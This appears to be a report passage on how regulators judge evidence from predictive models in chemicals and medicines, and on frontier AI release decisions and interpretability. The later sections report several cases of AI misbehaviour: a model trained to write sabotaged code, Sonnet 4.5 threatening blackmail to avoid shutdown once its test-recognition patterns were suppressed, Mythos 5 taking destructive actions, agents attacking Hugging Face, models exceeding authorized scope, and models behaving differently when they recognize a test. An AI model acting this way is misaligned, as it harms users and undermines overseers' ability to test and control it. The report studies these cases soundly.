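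An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it appears to still apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying them don't start until December 2027, so it may have little effect before then. A patient whose doctor used an AI medical device will generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because most such devices are not listed in Annex III.

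Article 86 also leaves the explanation to the organization that made the decision. Hullman reports computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg's argument that this is a weak safeguard when the organization doesn't want to reveal its reasons. Different methods give very different explanations of the same prediction, so a lender or insurer could choose a convenient one that is still faithful by some definition.

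Article 14's warning about over-reliance fits the experimental results better than the US condition does, but it doesn't establish whether a product's users catch its errors. Regulators could ask makers to repeat Jabbour's experiment with their own product, giving its intended users some predictions known to be wrong and measuring how many they reject. That would show whether human review works for that product, with or without an explanation.

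## What regulators ask of predictions about chemicals and medicines

Laws on medical AI rely heavily on doctors to notice bad predictions. Regulators of chemicals and drugs more often judge the evidence for a prediction themselves, and did so long before today's neural networks. Chemical safety regulators agreed in 2004 to ask for an explanation of the mechanism only "if possible". The main difference in newer rules for medicines is what regulators ask for instead of that explanation.

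### A formula instead of a test on fish

A company that wants to sell a new solvent may have to show how poisonous it is to fish. It could expose fish to the solvent or calculate the toxicity from the structure of the molecule. The formulas and programs that do this calculation are called quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, says in *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships Project* that they save time, money and animals. Gissi, a scientific officer at the European Chemicals Agency, points out in *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (2023) that many chemical regulations allow them.

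A QSAR can be very simple. Suppose that experiments on a few hundred solvents lead to the formula

log₁₀ C = 1.5 − 0.9·log₁₀ K.

Here C is the concentration that kills half the fish in four days, in millimoles per liter, and K is how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. If K is 100, C is about 0.5. If K is 1,000, C is about 0.06, so the more fat-soluble chemical is about eight times as toxic.

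OECD (2004) set out five things that should accompany a model like this when a regulator considers it:

1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts. "Toxic to fish" is too vague, because different experiments would measure it differently.
2. An unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions.
3. A defined domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals for which the model is reliable.
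4. Appropriate measures of how well the model fits its own data and how well it predicts new cases.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The fish formula has a mechanistic interpretation. Fat-soluble chemicals build up in the membranes around the fish's cells and disrupt them, so it makes sense that K predicts toxicity. A neural network that uses 1,000 computed properties of each molecule may have no such interpretation. According to the OECD's notes, that alone is no reason to reject the model. The fifth principle is meant to ensure that somebody considers how the model's inputs could be connected to the toxicity and records the answer.

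The OECD is therefore asking for something closer to an explanation of the phenomenon than of the model. In the notes, it also accepts that one model may have several mechanistic interpretations, much as both stress and distance could account for the aftershock network's success. Once a model works, a developer can probably find a plausible story for almost any set of inputs. In its later guidance, the OECD expects developers to say whether they chose the inputs to fit a known mechanism or interpreted them afterwards. An assessor has good reason to give an interpretation more weight if the mechanism guided the choice of inputs.

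Companies that sell QSAR software don't always publish the algorithm. In 2004 the OECD warned that this was likely to be a barrier to acceptance, because nobody could independently establish how well such a model performs. The OECD has since softened its position. An assessor with the software can rerun a prediction without seeing the full algorithm, and authorities may decide this is enough for some purposes.

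### Where a model stops applying

Suppose the developers of the fish formula used only alcohols and similar solvents, with values of K between 1 and 10,000. A company applies the formula to a new chemical with a K of 100, which is inside that range. The formula gives a lethal concentration of 0.5, because K is its only input. But the new molecule contains an epoxide, a strained ring of atoms that reacts readily with proteins, so it may kill fish at a far lower concentration.

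The chemical is outside the model's domain of applicability. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes almost the same case and advises assessors to disregard the prediction unless there is a valid justification for using it, even though the chemical's measured properties are in range. A domain can have limits on chemical structure, physical properties, mechanism of toxicity and the size of the predicted effect. The OECD doesn't prescribe how to set these limits. Developers can usually report better accuracy by making them narrower, but then fewer companies can use the model.

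A prediction outside the boundary may still be reliable. The developers may have left epoxides out only because nobody had tested any at the time. If new experiments show that the model predicts similar epoxides well, an assessor can treat the prediction as more reliable than the boundary suggests. This is a practical way to handle distribution shift when data on similar chemicals exist.

The OECD wrote the 2023 framework because regulators had learned that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. It adds four principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the chemical must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. Assessors break these into a checklist and rate their uncertainty about each item as low, medium or high. They can generally accept a prediction if it meets all the most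 important items with low or medium uncertainty.

Knowledge of the mechanism matters more at this stage than the words "if possible" suggest. A model might predict that a chemical won't cause skin allergies when chemists know that it binds to proteins, which is how many skin allergies begin. The company then has to explain why the prediction should stand. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can therefore be a reason to doubt a prediction, even when nobody can explain the model that made it.

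A reliable prediction may also be too imprecise to use. Suppose a rule applies to chemicals with a solubility below 0.10 mg per liter, and a model predicts 0.09 mg per liter with high uncertainty. The regulator can't tell whether the rule applies. The same prediction would be good enough if the threshold were 10 mg per liter.

The framework sets no minimum accuracy because, according to the OECD, scientists have not agreed on one and it should vary with the purpose. Some of the experts who drafted the framework wanted more guidance on how to measure a model's performance on new chemicals. The OECD replied that there was no scientific consensus on this either, and that validating models was the developers' job. This leaves a gap, because assessors still have to decide whether the developers validated their models properly. A second edition, OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), adds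 a standard form for results based on several predictions.

### An untested impurity in a tablet

Making a drug usually involves reactive chemicals, and traces of them can remain in the finished tablet. A few might damage DNA and cause cancer. *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7, sets out the approach to these impurities that drug regulators and companies agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

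Suppose a patient takes 100 mg of a drug each day, and 50 parts per million of it is an untested impurity. The patient swallows 5 micrograms (µg) of the impurity a day. The company needs to know whether the impurity would cause mutations in an Ames test. In this test, a laboratory takes bacteria that can't make a nutrient they need and exposes them to the chemical. Some mutations restore that ability, so if many more colonies than usual grow, the chemical is probably damaging DNA.

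The company can begin with computer predictions. M7 recommends two programs of different kinds. One uses rules written by experts, such as a rule that certain nitrogen groups attached to a carbon ring can react with DNA. The other is a statistical model that has learned from the results of past Ames tests. What the company does next depends on the two results:

- If neither program finds a warning sign, called a structural alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. It needs no further tests for genetic damage as long as patients receive no more than 1 mg a day.
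- If either program finds an alert, the company can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below a daily limit, normally 1.5 µg. In this example it would have to remove 70% of the impurity.
- If one program can't make a prediction because the impurity is outside its domain, the company can't count that as a negative result. An expert has to review the case.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) gives laboratory results precedence over the programs' predictions. If the Ames test is negative, the company can ignore the alert. If it is positive and the company can't get the impurity below the limit, a negative result in a suitable animal study can still clear the impurity.

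The 1.5 µg limit comes from a decision about how much harm to tolerate, a judgment of inductive risk that regulators made once for nearly all drugs. They accept one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people who take the impurity for life. To calculate the limit, toxicologists start with the dose that causes tumors in half the animals tested and assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. Half is 50,000 times as large as 1 in 100,000, so they divide the dose by 50,000. If that dose is equivalent to 75 mg a day for a person, the limit is 1.5 µg a day. ICH calls this "a highly hypothetical concept" and thinks the true risk is much smaller. But ICH excludes a few groups of very potent chemicals from the limit, including the nitrosamines, because even 1.5 µg of them could be too much.

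Missing a mutagen is more serious than raising a false alarm. If both programs wrongly clear an impurity, patients could receive up to 1 mg of it a day, more than 600 times the limit for a suspected mutagen, without any further testing of the impurity.

### When the two programs disagree

A second program helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, and that each program misses 20% of the mutagens and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless impurities. One program alone would clear 720 impurities, including 40 mutagens. If the programs' errors are unrelated, both would clear only 586, including 8 mutagens, but the company would have to investigate 222 harmless impurities instead of 120.

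An alert from one program is enough to require action, but an expert can overrule it by giving reasons. Suppose the statistical program flags an impurity because it shares a fragment with ten known mutagens. A toxicologist could overrule the alert after finding that all ten also contain a second, highly reactive group that the impurity lacks, or that the drug itself contains the same fragment and tested negative in an Ames test. An expert can also overrule a negative prediction.

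The rule-based program makes this review easier because the toxicologist can read the rule and dispute it. M7 therefore combines a readable model of the kind Rudin prefers with one that may be opaque, and leaves a person to settle any conflict between them. This approach depends on a lot of prior knowledge. According to EMA's document, scientists understand how a molecule's structure relates to its reactivity with DNA well enough that a mutagen is unlikely to be outside a program's domain. Toxicologists couldn't review a prediction of liver damage with the same confidence if they didn't know how the damage occurs.

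Some evidence suggests that expert review helps. A 2013 industry white paper, *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, compared drug companies' methods. At every company, at least 78% of the negative predictions from a rule-based program were right. Adding expert review, a second model or both often raised this above 90%. These percentages depend partly on how many of the chemicals were mutagenic, so they don't give the error rate for a new set of impurities.

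In *Establishing best practise in the application of expert review of mutagenicity*, Amberg, Barber and colleagues complained that M7 had largely left open what counts as a review. Regulators have since answered part of the complaint. For an impurity outside one program's domain, EMA's document lists three acceptable approaches, taken from a later paper led by Amberg. The expert can compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another validated program of the same kind. The document doesn't say how similar the chemicals must be, so two experts could still reach different conclusions.

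The programs also change while a drug is being developed. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, by Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, points out that developers usually release a new version every year, while a drug takes six or seven years to develop. An impurity that a program cleared in the first year might trigger an alert by the time the company applies for approval. According to Lhasa Limited, which sells both rule-based and statistical programs, the FDA goes beyond the minimum in its own reviews. It uses one rule-based program and two statistical ones, so that at least one of the statistical programs is likely to give a valid prediction.

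### Seven steps for AI evidence about drugs

M7 can be specific because it covers one property and because a laboratory can check the answer. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers many kinds of AI evidence about drugs, so it describes a procedure instead of naming the models to use. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, would take seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
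2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The sponsor rates these two factors separately. The FDA took the idea from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical cases.

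Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after each dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk, based on laboratory results and other baseline data, and send those people home. The model's prediction would be the only basis for deciding who stays, so the model's influence is high. Someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction without proper treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

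Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and a camera system with an AI model checks how full each vial is. Too little liquid could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high again. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium. If the manufacturer stopped measuring the sample, the risk would become high even with the same camera and model, and the sponsor would need stronger evidence.

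The vial case also shows that a second source of evidence can be weaker than it looks. Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a faulty machine underfills 10% of the batch, the sample will almost certainly include at least one bad vial. If the machine underfills 1%, the chance is only about 39%, and only the camera is likely to catch the fault. Before calling the model's influence low, the sponsor and the FDA should ask which of the model's mistakes the other evidence would reveal.

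### What the FDA wants to see

The FDA may ask the sponsor of a high-risk model to describe the model's inputs, structure and parameters and explain why it chose this kind of model. It may also ask where the data came from, how the sponsor trained the model, and how it kept the test data separate, for example by taking them from a different clinical trial. The sponsor may have to provide all of this, along with performance results that include margins of error. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little.

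The margins matter a lot for Drug A. Suppose the test data include 20 people who had the reaction, and the model correctly flagged all 20. A model that misses 14% of such people would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all 20, so the sponsor couldn't claim from this result that the model never misses one. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the sponsor would need about 300 people who had the reaction, and no misses.

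The list doesn't include influence scores, heat maps or any other post-hoc explanation. The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks the sponsor for a detailed account of how the model was built. Rudin would not consider that account a substitute for a readable model. The FDA's approach is close to what Babic and colleagues recommend. The FDA also says that if a person will use the model's output to make a decision, the sponsor should test the person and the model together. Jabbour's experiment with biased predictions shows why testing the model alone isn't enough.

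If the model fails at step 7, the sponsor could still continue the project by adding other evidence so that less depends on the model, testing the model more rigorously, giving it more training data, introducing safeguards, or changing the modeling approach. If none of these works, the sponsor has to drop or redefine that use of the model. As a safeguard, the sponsor of Drug A might keep low-risk participants in the clinic for 12 hours instead of sending them straight home, to catch reactions that begin early.

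In July 2026, the US health department's guidance list still listed the FDA guidance as a draft issued in January 2025, so there was no revised text. According to the FDA's announcement of the draft, the agency had received more than 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers and had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. It gave the public 90 days to comment on the draft. Even a final version would consist of recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfies the law.

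### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

European regulators have proposed asking for an explanation of the model as well. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's manufacturing standards for medicines. European inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for inspectors, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft covers AI models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

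The draft requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92 of every 100 cracked vials, the model has to catch at least 92. A manufacturer that has never measured its inspectors' performance would have to do so first. The test data must cover all the common and rare variations that will occur in use, and employees who develop the model must not have had access to those data. Where this is impossible, someone who might have seen the test data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

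During testing, the system must also record which features contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. People then review these features before approving the test results. Suppose most photographs of cracked vials came from one production line, where a lamp leaves a bright reflection on the glass. The model might learn to reject vials with the reflection. It would do well on test photographs from the same lines, but a heat map could show that its decisions depended on the reflection instead of the crack.

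This is a better use of post-hoc explanations than giving doctors a heat map with every diagnosis. The reviewers can look at many decisions at once, before the model affects any patient, and they know what a crack looks like. It is closer to how researchers found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. But the draft doesn't require anyone to check that the explanations are faithful to the model.

The draft treats confidence scores separately. The system should log the model's confidence in each test result where applicable, and manufacturers should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. For example, a camera system could pass 9,850 vials in a batch of 10,000 to the normal process and send the other 150 to a human inspector. If the model's average confidence in the 9,850 is 99.9% and the model is well calibrated, about 10 of those results should be wrong.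 The manufacturer could use the logged scores to check the calibration, but the draft doesn't call for this check.

Once the model is in use, the manufacturer must watch for a drop in performance and for inputs unlike those in the tests. The draft gives a change in lighting as an example of a cause.

### The objection to banning language models

The draft excludes models from critical uses if they keep learning while in use or can give different outputs for identical inputs. It therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses. In less critical work, manufacturers may use them if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

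This ban has little to do with whether people can explain the model. A neural network with millions of weights is allowed if nobody changes it after testing and it always gives the same answer to the same photograph. Regulators have a practical reason for this distinction, because test results are less informative about a model that may have changed after the test. That reason is weaker for models whose answers vary randomly, since a manufacturer could run such a model many times on each test case and measure how often it is wrong.

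GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many of the organizations that commented on the draft opposed a ban on particular technologies. They wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and on how critical that use is, which is roughly the FDA's approach. In response, EMA was reassessing the exclusion of generative AI and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice, according to *Annex 22*.

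The European draft isn't final either. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by August, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). The inspectors plan to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife, another vendor. The section on explanations could still change before then.

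### Who decides that the evidence is enough

| Rule | Explanation required | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles and framework | A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | Domain of applicability, tests on new chemicals, accuracy for similar chemicals | The authority that applies the regulation |
| ICH M7 | Enough information to judge the mechanism, and reasons for overruling a prediction | Two different programs, or an Ames test | The company's experts, then the drug regulator |
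| FDA draft | A description of the model and how the sponsor built it | Performance on independent data, in proportion to risk | The sponsor and the FDA, either of which can find the model inadequate |
| Annex 22 draft | A review of the features behind the test results | Performance at least equal to the old process, and confidence scores | The manufacturer, which must keep records of the tests |

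Under the three rules for medicines, the company makes the first judgment and has an interest in a favorable one. The drafts try to limit this bias by getting the company to decide early how it will judge the model, since a company that chose its measure of success afterwards could pick whichever one made the model look best. Under Annex 22, an expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for the pass mark, and the company must approve it before testing starts. The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the model risk and the plan with the agency before carrying out the plan.

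M7 has a stronger safeguard, because a regulator who doubts an expert's reasons can ask for an Ames test. The FDA has no equally simple check on the model for Drug A. The sponsor could keep everyone in the clinic for another trial and compare the model's predictions with what happened, but that would delay the savings it wanted from the model.

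## Releasing frontier AI models before they are understood

A drug company that follows the FDA's draft has to state the question it will use its model to answer. The developer of a large language model can't do that, because people use the same model to write code, summarize contracts and plan experiments. In the US, the developer also doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. It decides when the evidence is good enough, even for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Nobody, including their developers, can yet explain in detail how these models work.

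### A brain scan by 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers have to understand how AI models work before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Amodei's main worry is that a model could learn to deceive people. Developers can test a model by watching what it does, but that reveals little about a model that behaves well only during tests. He compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He makes a similar argument about misuse. People can trick a model into giving dangerous help in a huge number of ways, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. If developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model holds, they might be able to block all the tricks at once. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage decisions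 that lenders must by law be able to explain.

Amodei hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models, which would probably find a wide range of faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was slower. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced models by 2030 to 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

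He made three proposals to close this gap. More researchers should work on interpretability, in universities as well as companies. Governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He didn't want governments to mandate the scans, because nobody knew yet what such a law should require. The US should also restrict exports of AI chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

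The lead looks too short by Amodei's own estimates. If the "geniuses" arrived in 2027, a two-year lead would end in 2029, a year before the earliest date in his forecast. Amodei answers that partial progress is still useful, since every advance helps researchers find more of a model's faults.

### Doubts among interpretability researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is less hopeful about reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote that he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defense among several, alongside methods such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal a hidden aim and training it to be more forthcoming. He also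 objects to dismissing behavioral tests as unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarizes him as saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, the simple models that Goodfire used to recover fragment length from Pleiades.

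Nanda (2025) therefore wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead choose tasks on which it can measure whether a method helps with a safety problem in today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers found steering, which strengthens or weakens one pattern in the network's activity, more useful than more complex methods. The National Hurricane Center judged DeepMind's hurricane model in a similar way, by what it added to the forecasts.

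Both men want more interpretability research. If Amodei's forecast is right, delaying release by several years could give developers a dependable way to find a model's faults. Nanda's forecast implies that the same delay would give them only a better partial check, so they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Reading words that a model doesn't write

Researchers can already read some of what happens inside a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that one of Anthropic's models is in a position to write, even if it never writes them.

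A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, it multiplies the list by a fixed table, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next. Applying W directly to an earlier list often gives nonsense, because the layers can store the same concept in different ways. The lens corrects for this in four steps:

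1. Change the list h at one layer very slightly, and measure how the final lists change for that token and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result, J, describes the layer's usual effect on what the model goes on to write.
3. Multiply a list from any new text by J and then by W. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are W·J·h.
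4. Read off the words with the highest scores.

Suppose the list has only two numbers. In the last layer the first number stands for "spider" and the second for "ant", but an earlier layer stores them the other way round. If the earlier list is (1, 3), reading it directly gives "ant" the higher score. J switches the numbers to (3, 1), so the lens correctly puts "spider" first.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these words affect the answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a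 smaller model.

The swap might have worked only because the "ant" pattern already contained a trace of "6". To check this, the team also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

The team calls the activity that a small number of these word patterns can describe the J-space. In another test, they estimated the pattern for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over texts that implied the concept. Only about 10 to 15% of the variation in these patterns was in the J-space. They swapped each part separately in 90 questions:

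| Part of the pattern swapped | Questions with the intended answer |
|---|---|
| The part in the J-space | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 6% |

The small part in the J-space therefore produced most of the effect, and the part outside it also had most of its effect through the J-space.

### How much of the model the lens covers

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity in any layer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active patterns, Sonnet 4.5 could answer almost no multi-step questions, but it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests. They also gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

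So the lens reveals a good deal about step-by-step reasoning and much less about routine processing. If a harmful habit were routine in the way grammar is, the lens might miss it. Some evidence suggests it won't always miss such habits. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens listed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers, even when the code looked unremarkable.

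An older estimate of coverage comes from Amodei's essay. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% or less. This figure measures something different from the 10% figure, and neither measures how much of the model's behavior researchers can explain.

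Anthropic invited outside reviews of the study and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one review, Nanda reports that he reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the lens to help suggest what auditors should investigate, but he also expects many false alarms and doesn't expect it to flag everything important. He adds that the lens finds what a model has stored, such as an intermediate number in a sum, but reveals little about how the model computed it.

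A tool like this can be worth using and still be a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 of 100,000 tasks, and a lens flags 70 of those tasks and 2% of the honest ones. Auditors would have 2,068 flagged tasks to read, of which 70, or about 3%, would involve deception. The same number of tasks chosen at random would include only about two deceptive ones. But the lens would miss 30 deceptive tasks, so the auditors couldn't assume that an unflagged task was honest. Nobody knows the real rates for a frontier model. Researchers can measure how often a tool finds faults they planted, but faults that arise by accident may look different.

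New models also arrive faster than researchers can study the old ones. Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5, and the newest model in the study was Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By the time the study appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Running the lens on a new model takes little compute, according to Nanda, who found that 10 short texts were enough to produce a usable version. Working out what the words mean, and whether they matter, takes much longer.

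### The evidence behind GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's capability tests had shown that the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates this capability "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached. Because the tests showed that Astra could do serious damage, OpenAI needed other evidence that the model would not do so.

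Most of that evidence was about behavior. OpenAI tested whether people inside and outside the company could trick Astra into giving forbidden help, and found it much harder to trick than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. It also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. After release, OpenAI monitors Astra's conduct whenever outside users give it access to tools. It first gave access to a selected group of organizations and kept advanced cyber help out of the public version, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

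The safety overview cites no evidence from inside the network. The nearest substitute was the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for using it. Losing its J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on math problems much less when it wrote out the steps, apparently because the text held information the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity. On hard problems, then, much of the reasoning may appear in the text.

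But OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and it still released the model with limits. This makes the halved number of flags harder to interpret, because a monitor can flag only what it can detect. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI named activation monitoring, an interpretability method that checks the network's internal activity, as one idea it might add later.

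### Interpretability in Anthropic's releases

When Anthropic releases a model, it reports interpretability results in a document called a system card. These results supplement its behavioral tests and have not stopped it from releasing a model when the tests looked acceptable.

According to the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is useful because it suggests that teaching the model more rules might not be enough. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was better aligned than models from other developers, and it released Fable 5, which behaves in much the same way.

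Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests found no new worrying behavior. Most AI medical devices have reached the US market in a similar way, by being shown to be equivalent to a device already on sale. Comparing models this way saves work, but it can't reveal a fault they share.

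Outside readers have criticized the confidence of these judgments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Drug regulators reduce the same problem by asking for two different kinds of program to screen impurities. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for controlling models. He quotes Anthropic's own assessment that the risk from Opus 4.8 was very low, but higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. He considers the lack of a disaster so far only modest evidence that the risk is small.

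### Models that recognize a test

Behavioral tests reliably predict how a model will act in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. With a river-forecasting network, developers can compare the weather in the test data with the weather in ordinary use. A language model, however, may detect small signs that a situation is artificial and respond to them. Interpretability may be able to reduce this weakness.

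Anthropic found this in a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened to blackmail him, but before it wrote anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words and other similar patterns, then reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

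The original result looked like evidence of good character, but it may have depended partly on the model recognizing a test. Repeating the original experiment would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same artificial emails. Still, the suppression experiment doesn't establish how the model would treat a real executive, because suppressing a pattern puts the network in a state that normal use may never produce. In his review, Nanda also warns that errors in the lens probably matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it.

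Anthropic has met the same difficulty just before a release. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondhand summary, suppressing these patterns in Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the finding. If that is accurate, Anthropic had a specific reason from interpretability to doubt its own tests but did not consider it strong enough to delay the release. Gambhir and colleagues' advice to decide beforehand what an explanation would change is especially relevant here, because a company that runs such an experiment days before a launch could easily find a reason to go ahead whatever the result.

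### Stopping without an explanation

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The same kind of evidence had supported the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose safety overview reports that it stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol did.

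A failed test can justify delaying a release even if nobody knows why the model failed. If an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, the developer has seen the fault directly. A passed test is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently in situations the developer didn't think of, or because it recognized the test. Knowing why the model failed becomes more important when the developer tries to repair the fault. Retraining might teach the model to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the test, and the model could get the same passing score either way.

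OpenAI had also stopped work during the summer without waiting for an explanation. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems, set new safety and security requirements, and then restarted a large training run on 28 August. It kept a significant number of other Astra workloads paused until they met its new security standard.

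Isolation, like a test record, is a substitute for explanation, but it works by restricting what a model can do. A model running on a computer with no internet connection can't attack a website, whatever the model is computing. This protection lasts only as long as the isolation does, and a developer has to give up much of that isolation to sell the model to the public.

### Competition and the calls to slow down

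Delaying a model's release can also do harm, including to safety. If OpenAI's tests are right, Astra is harder to trick and misbehaves less often than Sol, so delaying it would have left customers with a model that is worse in both respects. But Astra is also more capable, so its mistakes could do more damage. If it misbehaved half as often but each case did three times as much harm, the total harm would rise by half. A delay would also postpone whatever the model contributes to research and medicine, which is the loss from delay in the rule for deciding whether to study a model first.

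A company that waits alone also risks losing customers to a competitor, and the public may be no safer if the competitor releases a similar model anyway. Amodei made the same argument about countries in 2025, writing that a slowdown would be essentially impossible if the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

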